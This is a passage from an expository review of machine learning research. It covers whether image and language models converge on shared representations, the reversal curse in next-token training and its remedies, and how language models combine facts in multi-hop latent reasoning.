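Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, obtained a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models, with k = 10 and a gallery of 1,024 items from Wikipedia. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of the ten neighbours. Random lists would share about 0.1 (10 × 10/1,024), and identical representations would share all ten.

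Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better had higher alignment scores with image models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether this indicates strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences left to explain.

Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with the size of a model's internal state, even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairs and measuring how high unrelated items could score.

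After this correction, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (the measure used earlier to compare monolingual models) fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

### From 1,024 items to 15 million

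In a small gallery, two models may give an item the same nearest neighbour because the gallery has no closer match. If the gallery contains only two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in almost any sensible model. With thousands of cars, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the image model and a caption about the same make in the language model.

Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the gallery. With k fixed at 10, the score fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million, or from 1.35 shared neighbours to 0.08. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Enlarging the gallery should lower the score somewhat, since ten neighbours are a much smaller fraction of a larger gallery. But pairs of language models, and pairs of image models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged galleries, so gallery size alone doesn't explain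 the drop.

The score barely changed when k grew with the gallery. At one hundredth of the gallery, k is about 10 for 1,024 items and 150,000 for 15 million. Two models can agree on a neighbourhood of 150,000 items if both can distinguish broad categories, such as cars and buildings. Koepke and colleagues argue that the original test, which used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, measured the same coarse agreement. They make the same argument about the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues still found among 1,024 items after their correction.

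Even 0.008 is far above chance. Two random lists of ten from 15 million items would share, on average, 10/15,000,000 of their entries, so the score is about 12,000 times the chance level. (Koepke and colleagues put it at roughly 800 times, which is what their formula gives for a gallery of one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and that an overlap of about 1 percent is a sign of partial, coarse agreement, however unlikely it would be by chance.

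Suppose two models sort the 15 million items into the same 12,000 groups of 1,250, but arrange the items inside each group in unrelated ways. In both models, each item's ten neighbours come from the same 1,250 items, so on average the models share 10/1,250, or 0.008, of those neighbours. Two models could therefore get this score without agreeing on anything inside the groups. Agreeing on 12,000 groups would still be an achievement, but the real agreement may be coarser. In the examples Koepke and colleagues display, most of the matches that survive in large galleries are near-duplicates their filter missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently.

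Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues in newer language models, using the original 1,024 items. It partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or a test of common sense, but levelled off on harder tests of knowledge and reasoning. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average. The image models varied in size but came from one family, so the study did not test what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

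Short captions might explain the missing agreement, since they leave out most of what a photograph shows. To test this, the researchers used another AI model to help write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. The researchers then calculated the distance between every pair of items in each model and correlated the two sets of distances. On this measure, agreement between image and text models reached only 51 to 58 percent of the level between image models. On centred kernel alignment, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, it reached 83 to 92 percent.

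Koepke and colleagues conclude from this that text and image models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. However, one of their results suggests that the models also share some fine structure when captions are detailed enough. When they compared distances only among photographs of the same class, agreement between image and text models was 77 to 85 percent of the level among image models, a higher percentage than for all photographs together. This comparison is rough because the two percentages have different ceilings.

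### Evidence for closer agreement

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) argue that the structure shared by language and vision models reflects meaning. They fitted a linear map from one model's internal states to the other's, using pairs of images and captions, and tested how well it predicted new pairs. Prediction was best in the middle and later layers. Turning the images grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not notably worsen the predictions, but removing the objects or the background did.

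Their most direct challenge to the coarse reading uses pairs of images that an image generator produced from the same prompt, with the better image in each pair already chosen by human raters. For every pair of models tested, the preferred images matched the prompt more closely in the models' internal states. Since both images depict the same prompt, knowing the general category would not be enough to separate them.

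Other results from the same study suggest a looser kind of agreement. When the map predicted image states from captions, reducing a caption to its nouns or scrambling its word order did not make the predictions worse. For a caption like "dog bites man", the words were apparently enough without their order. Scrambling did make predictions worse in the other direction, from images to captions, but the language model's states for scrambled sentences may simply be harder to predict. A fitted map can also succeed when two models arrange the same information differently, so this method is more lenient than counting neighbours.

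The most recent re-examination, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), compares the scores of separately trained text and image models with those of untrained models with random weights, models trained jointly on images and captions, and pairs of models from the same medium. On two datasets with good human-written captions, the best separately trained pairs scored above 0.3, higher than the jointly trained models CLIP and SigLIP 2 but lower than a newer jointly trained model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. Pairs from the same medium scored about 0.5.

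CLIP's lower score in this comparison is surprising, since it was trained to match images with captions. It can pick the right caption for a picture, which separately trained image and text models can't do without some way of converting between their representations. The nearest-neighbour score evidently doesn't measure that ability, so it is a poor guide to whether one model could use another's concepts.

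Herbst and colleagues also found that the levelling-off depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, including recent ones, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on a set of careful descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with alignment. The caption results weaken the claim that the trend has stopped, but they don't address the objection about gallery size, because these tests again used ten neighbours out of 1,024.

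All these scores are correlational, like a probe's accuracy. A better test is to connect the models and see whether the combined system works. Merullo and colleagues (2022), cited by Huh and colleagues, passed an image model's states to a language model through a single linear map. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. They trained the map on captioned images, which gave it some help, but a linear map can only recombine what the image model already represents. The language model could evidently use much of that information.

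### Shared structure without a shared reality

Some of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) separate five claims: that models of different media share a structure, that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures reality at its most fundamental. They defend only the first. Koepke and colleagues' results mainly cast doubt on the claim that the structure is growing toward a single common form, but they also make it hard to accept Ramidi and Scharp's suggestion that the representations are nearly identical in structure.

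In one striking study that Ramidi and Scharp cite, researchers matched an image model's categories to a language model's without any paired examples, and got all ten right in the best case. But telling ten categories apart requires only coarse agreement between the two models.

Ramidi and Scharp argue against the Platonic reading using the example of dragons. The word "dragon" lies close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, the equivalent Portuguese words also lie close together, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The text and images share this structure even though there are no dragons for it to reflect. People wrote the texts and made the pictures, so models may agree because they have learned from the same human habits of description. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, goes further and suggests that part of the measured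 alignment may be spurious correlation. The shuffled baselines make chance an unlikely explanation for the scores, but they can't show whether the alignment comes from a shared world or from the shared ways people depict it.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns things that are visible in photographs. A photograph can show someone lifting a coat from a hook, but it rarely shows who owns the coat or whether the owner agreed. Stealing a coat and borrowing one therefore fall into the same coarse visual category, and the representations in text and image models match least on finer distinctions like this one. Matching representations of cars and cathedrals are weak evidence that separately trained models will share a concept of theft, and even weaker evidence that they will share values.

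## Facts learned in one direction and not the other

A language model trained on "A is B" can usually answer what A is, but often can't answer which thing is B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure. It is a problem for the view that models store facts in an abstract form, because a fact stored that way should be accessible from any direction.

### Fictional and real celebrities

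Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities so that GPT-3 could not have learned about them in pretraining. Each training document was a short sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 people, and the description always came first for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers used 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order it appeared in. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked it about the facts in new wording.

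When the question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time and the right description 50 percent of the time (a description is harder to reproduce word for word). Accuracy fell to 0.1 percent or less when the question reversed the order. A model can answer wrongly and still have partial knowledge, so the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes.

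The order of an instruction also mattered. Llama-1 models followed rules of the form "Answer this question with this answer" more than 80 percent of the time, but rules of the form "Answer with this when you see this question" less than 7 percent of the time. A developer's rule of conduct could have either order. For example, "Refuse when someone asks for help with a theft" puts the response before the situation, like the instructions the models rarely followed.

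The researchers also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given only her name. This is weaker evidence than the fictional test because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data gave the names in one order or both, the score depended on the prompt, and GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without any such training showed the same asymmetry.

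Newer models still fail to reverse facts when researchers control the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found near-zero reversal in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found the same in Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from 2025. Neither study covers the largest models of 2026. Those models have probably seen most well-known facts in both orders, but *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that more text won't remove the problem. Word frequencies are so uneven that many facts remain rare even in trillions of tokens, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

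### What next-token training teaches

The failure follows fairly directly from the training objective. Take the sentence "Mara wrote Tides". If each word is one token, the model's loss on it is

loss = −log P(Mara) − log P(wrote | Mara) − log P(Tides | Mara wrote)

Training lowers this loss, so the last term rewards the model for predicting "Tides" from "Mara". The loss doesn't reward the reverse prediction, because no term contains the probability of "Mara" given "Tides".

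Suppose a toy model has to learn two facts, "Mara wrote Tides" and "Ivo wrote Embers". It ignores the word "wrote" and keeps a separate score for each possible answer to each cue. All the scores start at 0, so every answer has a probability of 25 percent. With a learning rate of 1, one training step on the first fact raises the score of "Tides" as an answer to "Mara" by 0.75 and lowers the other three answers to "Mara" by 0.25 each. The probability of "Tides" given "Mara" rises from 25 to 48 percent, while the scores for the cue "Tides" stay where they were. After many steps on both facts, the probabilities are roughly these:

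| Cue | Mara | Ivo | Tides | Embers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ivo | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tides | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Embers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Given "Tides", the toy model rates Mara no higher than Ivo, just as GPT-3 rated the correct name no higher than a random one.

A real transformer stores its facts in shared weights rather than in a separate row for each cue, so training on one direction could in principle have improved the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest a possible reason it doesn't: the update may add information about Tides to the model's representation of Mara, but it need not add information about Mara to the representation of Tides. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a simplified one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts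 ends up with the same tie as the toy model.

The forward probabilities do contain the answer, because by Bayes' rule

P(Mara | Tides) ∝ P(Tides | Mara) × P(Mara)

But *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) points out that using this rule would mean trying every text that might have come before "Tides". A model doesn't do this search when it produces its next token.

Training on both orders removes most of the gap, as we would expect if the training objective caused it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this with artificial facts, so earlier training could not help. Accuracy was nearly the same in both directions once the training data included both orders. The study concluded that the failure comes from left-to-right training and not from a failure to understand inverse relations.

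### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The same models reverse facts easily when the facts are in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a statement followed by the reverse question, and even the smallest version answered almost perfectly. The answer was in the sentence just before the question, so Lampinen and colleagues ran a harder test by putting the whole set of celebrity sentences into Gemini's prompt. Gemini still scored near the maximum. When Gemini was fine-tuned on the same sentences and tested without them in the prompt, it scored near zero and always preferred names it had learned to produce as answers during training.

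A model could pass that test by finding the right sentence and copying the name beside it. Another of their tests required the model to invert the relation itself. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", it had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The model still did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin, perhaps because nonsense words are harder to work with in a long prompt.

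These results suggest that Gemini has a fairly general procedure for reversing relations, which it applies to sentences in its prompt but not to facts it learned in training. The procedure must be in the weights, since the prompt supplies only the facts. A near-zero score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept of an inverse relation. Training on a sentence stores the fact in a narrower form than the model can use when the sentence is in its prompt.

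Practice at reversing other facts doesn't close the gap. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 relations between artificial entities, and included the reverse of all but 200. The models could recall those 200 facts in the forward direction, and they could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero when they had to reverse the 200 from memory. Such a model could answer "Who did Plato teach?" from memory but would need to see "Plato taught Aristotle" to answer "Who taught Aristotle?". When the researchers put the relevant training sentence into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, the models reversed it well. They had learned to use the prompt this way from training documents that stated a fact in both directions. Without such documents, accuracy was only about 12 percent.

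Large models can sometimes retrieve the sentence themselves. Nwadike and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" in the US national anthem. GPT-4 gave the wrong line, although it could give the later line when shown the earlier one. Llama-3-405B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed. When asked to write out the lines around the quoted one before answering, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B found the preceding line in every famous poem, speech and rhyme tested.

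Nwadike and colleagues explain this by repeated phrases in the training text. If a model has memorised the sequence P Q R P, it can get from R back to Q by continuing forward, from R to the second P and then from P to Q. A small transformer trained on such sequences did this perfectly. Real texts contain many of these loops. For example, the phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the anthem's Wikipedia article. The researchers can't trace a large model's answer to particular repetitions, so the loops are only a plausible explanation for the success of their prompt. Either way, the model recites the passage forward and then takes the answer from its own output, which improves recall but leaves the stored fact one-directional.

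A fine-tuned model can also sometimes reverse a fact that belongs to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on a hierarchy of categories and properties, with nonsense words in place of real ones, and it answered reversed questions better than chance. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may infer that eagles are birds partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings. Ordinary text connects theft with wrongdoing in many ways and in both orders, so a model can probably connect them in either direction. A new rule that a developer teaches in a few similar documents has fewer such connections to support it.

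Models have similar trouble combining two facts they learned separately. But fine-tuning on narrow examples can change behaviour very broadly, so the reversal curse doesn't mean that fine-tuning always generalises poorly.

### Masked training and separate entries

The curse depends on the kind of training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a language model trained with a different objective, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0. Masked training, one alternative to next-token training, hides some of the words in a text and trains the model to restore them from the words on either side. If "Mara" is hidden in "Mara wrote Tides", the model has to predict Mara from Tides, which next-token training on the same sentence doesn't require.

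Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two forms of masked training. BERT-Large, an older model designed for masked training, processes the whole sentence at once. Gemma-3 4B processes text only from left to right, so they put a masked copy before each text and trained Gemma to reproduce the complete text. They trained small models from scratch on the simplest facts, which consist of three symbols. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, but the test facts appeared only in the forward direction. The table gives accuracy on the reverse questions. The "source" is the A in "A is B".

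| Facts | Masked model | Left-to-right model with masked copies | Either model, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-symbol facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored near zero. In the last column, where the researchers never hid the source, accuracy fell to 0 percent, even though the model still saw the source during training. In another test they never hid B, and a masked model failed to produce B even in the forward direction. The model could use B to predict other words, but it had not learned to give B as an answer.

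Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether the repaired models stored one fact or two by comparing their internal states at the point of answering. If a model stored "A is B" as a single record, its forward and reverse states should be more closely related than its states for unrelated facts. In both kinds of model, the reverse state was far from the forward one. They then subtracted one state from the other and trained a linear probe to recognise the differences that came from a reversal. In the left-to-right models, the probe couldn't distinguish these from differences between unrelated facts. In the masked models, it mainly confused them with differences between facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models appear to store the two directions as separate entries.

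They caution that the probe tested only for linear structure. A consistent but nonlinear mapping could still connect each fact to its reverse. They also measured the states at the point of answering, where one has to produce "Tides" and the other "Mara", so the states should differ somewhat even if both draw on a single record. A more direct test would change the stored fact in one direction and check whether the answer in the other direction changes too. Berglund and colleagues cite an editing study in which such changes did not carry over, but that study did not examine models repaired by masked training.

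Models that store the two directions as separate entries can still do more than associate words. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the repaired models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". They produced the source only where it fit the relation, including in sentences whose word order they had never seen for that fact. Masking alone doesn't explain their success with new word orders, because training on "___ wrote Tides" is not the same as training on "Tides is by ___".

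Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, offer an explanation for this transfer. Masked diffusion models write text by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. In a one-layer version, a visible word B contributes to the score of A as the answer for a blank by

contribution = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports the answer A, regardless of word order. The attention weight α measures how much the blank draws on B, which depends on their positions. Training on "___ wrote Tides" raises Y(Mara, Tides), and the model uses the same number to fill in "Tides is by ___". Only α changes with the word order, and the researchers prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the attention scores behind α tend to rise and fall together in the two orders.

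In their experiments, one-layer diffusion models trained on a single order answered 34 to 56 percent of reversed questions correctly, compared with 0 percent for a left-to-right model. Accuracy rose to almost 100 percent with a position encoding that disturbs attention less. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the probability of the correct reversed answer also rose during forward-only fine-tuning, though it stayed below that of the correct forward answer.

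This theory fits well with the two-entry account. Y(Mara, Tides) applies in either word order, but the model uses a separate number, Y(Tides, Mara), to predict the title from the author. Masked training sets both numbers because it sometimes hides Mara and sometimes hides Tides. If it never hides Mara, Y(Mara, Tides) gets no training, which would explain the 0 percent scores. The stored association is therefore abstract over word order but still depends on which item is the cue. Jeon and colleagues note that they do not explain how a model learns which relations are inverses, or when it wrongly reverses a fact.

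### Training sentences that add no facts

Ma and colleagues obtained some reversal from ordinary next-token training by adding sentences they call an identity bridge, the simplest being "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which solution training produces.

A reduced version of their proof uses the toy example. Let each score be 1 if training requires the answer, and let x be the score for the reverse, which training never mentions:

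| Cue | Answer "Mara" | Answer "Tides" |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1 (bridge) | 1 (fact) |
| Tides | x | 1 (bridge) |

In the simplified transformer, training tends toward the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when the rows repeat a common pattern. Without the bridge, the two bridge scores are 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|, so the smallest value is at x = 0 and the model learns no reversal. With the bridge, the norm is about 2.24 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where the rows are identical. The simplest table now includes the reverse fact. (The full proof also includes words for the relation, which determine whether the answer is the author or the title.)

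In this solution, one pattern linking Mara and Tides serves both directions, so it is close to a unified fact. Ma and colleagues found the predicted weights in a trained one-layer model. For Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model, the evidence is only behavioural and much less consistent. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 invented couples, and accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the names were one-token numbers but only 10 percent when they were three tokens long.

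Whether the model learned the reversal depended on the wording of the bridge. Training on "The name of Alice is Alice" produced no reversal, and the model often learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Training on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", combined with repeated statements of the forward fact, did work. That sentence trains the model to produce "Alice" after "the wife of", though it never states that Bob's wife is Alice. This is consistent with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the source has to be a prediction target. A model with a unified record of the marriage shouldn't need such careful phrasing, so the pretrained Llama seems to have learned something less general than the solution in the proof.

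### A failure to bind concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the deeper cause is how models form concepts from names. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts in which each person or relation was a single symbol with its own learned representation. The training data gave the facts in both directions for some entities and in only one direction for others. The models generalised well to the missing directions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name instead, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.

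They propose two reasons. A transformer represents Mara in its early layers when it reads her name, but in its late layers when it is about to produce it, and nothing forces the two representations to match. What the model learns about Mara as a cue may therefore not be available when Mara is the answer. The other reason is that similar names interfere with each other during training. If a and b are the representations of two people, one training step changes a by

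Δa = −η‖α‖² gₐ − η(α·β) g_b

Here η is the learning rate, α and β are the patterns of activity that the two names produce in the previous layer, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b. Through the second term, the update for b also changes a, and this effect grows with the overlap between the two patterns. Learning about one Mara would then disturb what the model has learned about another.

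Studies that use one symbol per entity disagree about reversal. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' study, next-token models failed to reverse three-symbol facts of this kind. Wang and Sun succeeded, but they trained for three million steps and scored each answer against the concepts' own representations, and either difference might explain their result. Ma and colleagues' results for short and long names do support the idea that multi-token names make reversal harder.

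Wang and Sun then redesigned the model to predict the representation its own early layers would give the answer, instead of the next token. It therefore had to represent Mara the same way whether she was the cue or the answer. This restored much of the ability to reverse facts, without training on the missing directions. As the interference account predicts, performance fell when they added layers or let more entities share a first name or surname. Adding a memory layer that keeps different names apart improved performance considerably.

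Of the remedies tested so far, this is the strongest candidate for producing a unified fact, because it gives an entity the same representation in both roles and the model applies a learned inverse rule to new facts. But Wang and Sun had to specify in advance where in the network the concepts would form. The memory layer also assumes that every name refers to a different concept, which they say would impede learning when two names mean the same thing. A model built this way would struggle to learn that "stealing" and "taking what belongs to someone else without asking" are one concept.

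## Combining known parts in new ways

Compositional generalization is the ability to combine known parts in ways that did not appear in training. Someone who understands theft and has just learned what a carbon credit is can work out what stealing one would involve. A surface pattern covers only the combinations in the text it came from, so success with new combinations is good evidence of an abstract concept.

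In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a well-known test of this ability that pairs commands such as "walk twice" with sequences of actions. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, recurrent networks, a common kind of language model at the time, got almost every new command right. But when the training commands included "jump" only on its own, the best network got only about 1 percent of the new commands containing "jump" right, although it had learned "walk twice" and "run twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that a small transformer could recombine words about as well as people do after training on a long series of small artificial tasks in which word meanings kept changing. It still failed when a command required a longer output than any in training. These experiments show that a standard network can learn to recombine words, but not whether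 training on ordinary text teaches it to.

Much of the recent work uses two-step questions. "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" combines two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The answer can be written as

y = g(f(x))

where f goes from a city to its state and g from a state to its capital. The intermediate result, Texas, appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model has to answer at once, without writing anything down first, it must find Texas by latent reasoning, meaning reasoning done inside the model.

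### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". They traced the answer with the method they used for the multilingual prompts about "small". In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together lead to "Austin".

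The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. On the original Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku output "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, activating the California features would not have produced that answer. Haiku evidently has a procedure for finding a state's capital that works even when the state's features come from another prompt.

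The procedure also worked for places that are not US states, but the researchers had to activate the features for those places more strongly. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into a computation set up for states. The diagram also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku was using a general procedure and a specific association at the same time.

### Ruling out shortcuts

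Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model could give the right answer without representing Texas. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, describe two ways this can happen. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same documents, or it may guess the United States because that is often the right answer. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. This control depends on a good estimate of what was in the training data, which is hard to get for commercial models.

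In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so no model could have seen the combination before. The models did well at combining two invented facts when they could write out the steps, but failed when they could not. Without writing out the steps, they could still sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining.

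This success shows that models can do latent two-step reasoning without having memorised the answer. But given the failure, knowing two facts isn't enough to combine them, and it's unclear what is different about facts from pretraining.

### Combining facts, or going straight to the answer

Even without a memorised pair, a model may not compute the intermediate result. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 two-step tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word and translating it into Spanish, or going from a film to its director's year of birth. They measured the compositionality gap, which is

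gap = (both single steps right, combination wrong) / (both single steps right)

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20 to 100 percent across tasks. On a smaller set of four tasks, the gap fell from 72 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 percent for the 405-billion-parameter one, but most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes.

To find out how Llama computed its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the model's final word-prediction step to its intermediate states. This shows which words each state is closest to producing. In the Spanish task, the English opposite appeared first and its translation later. In the film task, the birth year appeared but the director did not. Results could differ even between similar tasks, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling it, and adding 100 and doubling it. In 82 percent of the examples, the intermediate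 result was either clearly present or almost absent, and whether it was present was only weakly related to accuracy on a task.

Llama tended to skip the intermediate result in tasks where a single fixed shift led from the input's representation to the answer's. Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated this shift from 100 examples and tested it on others. How well the shift fitted a task accounted for about 65 percent of the variation between tasks in how strongly the intermediate result appeared. A model that skips the intermediate result can therefore be using a pattern that covers many inputs, rather than memorised pairs. But the pattern applies to only one combination of steps. A model that goes straight from a film to its director's birth year has learned nothing it could reuse to find the director's nationality, whereas a model that first represents the director could use that representation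 for both.

Llama might still represent the director in a form the method can't decode, although a second decoding method and an intervention gave similar results. Correct answers to two-step questions therefore don't establish that the intermediate concept affects the answer, even after researchers have excluded memorised pairs. Establishing that requires an intervention like the California swap.

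### Invented people and their friends

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled both pretraining and fine-tuning. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy. A model that can combine facts could answer 600,000 questions about friends' attributes from the 700,000 single facts about attributes and friendships, without having to learn each answer separately.

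The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on several paraphrases of every biography. For one group of people, the pretraining text also included two-step statements, in one of several formats. The other group had only ordinary biographies, and nobody in it was a friend or enemy of anyone in the first group. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else.

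Models trained without the two-step statements recalled single facts almost perfectly but answered only about 1 percent of two-step questions correctly. Adding the statements to training raised accuracy on the remaining people in the first group to as much as 76 percent. Accuracy on the second group stayed at 1 to 2 percent in every format, although the models could recall most of the single facts about those people in most conditions. When training lacked the two-step statements, increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

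Accuracy also depended on how the two-step statements were written. When the only two-step text named the friend, as in "Ana's friend is Tom, who was born in May", accuracy stayed at 2 percent. Statements that left out the friend's name, such as "Ana's friend was born in May", raised it to 54 percent, or to 71 percent in a structured data format. The test questions don't name the friend either, so the models apparently needed training examples in the same form.

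Even the 76 percent may not reflect much combining. The models had not seen the test questions during fine-tuning, but the pretraining text already contained two-step statements about the same people, so the models may partly have recalled the combined facts. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1 to 2 percent for everyone, which supports this reading. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people, not a reusable procedure.

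These were small models trained on a narrow artificial world. Balesni and colleagues' success with one invented and one real fact suggests that a large model doesn't need both facts to have appeared in combinations during training. The two results are compatible if only one of the facts needs to have appeared that way.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that the fact used in the second step is the one that needs to appear in two-step training examples. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included two-step examples built from 95 percent of these facts (the practised facts). The model saw the other 5 percent (the isolated facts) only on their own.

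The table shows how the model did on new two-step questions. The last column gives the accuracy of a modified "looped" version, explained below.

| Fact used in the first step | Fact used in the second step | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
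| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

Suppose the question is again about Dallas. The standard model could use an isolated fact to get from Dallas to Texas, but not to get from Texas to Austin, even though it answered correctly when asked about each fact separately.

Later in training, the model had a representation of the intermediate entity, such as Texas, that held across contexts, including for isolated facts, so a missing representation is unlikely to be the explanation. The researchers tested this by replacing the entity's internal state at layer 5 with its state from a different fact, as if replacing the Texas reached from Dallas with the Texas reached from Houston. Early in training, this ruined the answer. Later, the model usually still answered correctly, and the success rate of these swaps rose together with its accuracy on new combinations.

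The problem was in the layers above. When the model learns "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a single fact, "Texas" is an input word, so the lower layers look up Austin and the upper layers only have to turn that representation into the output word. In the Dallas question, the model doesn't form a representation of Texas until layer 5. The upper layers must then look up Austin from Texas, which they have never learned to do. They learn it only if training includes two-step questions that use that fact.

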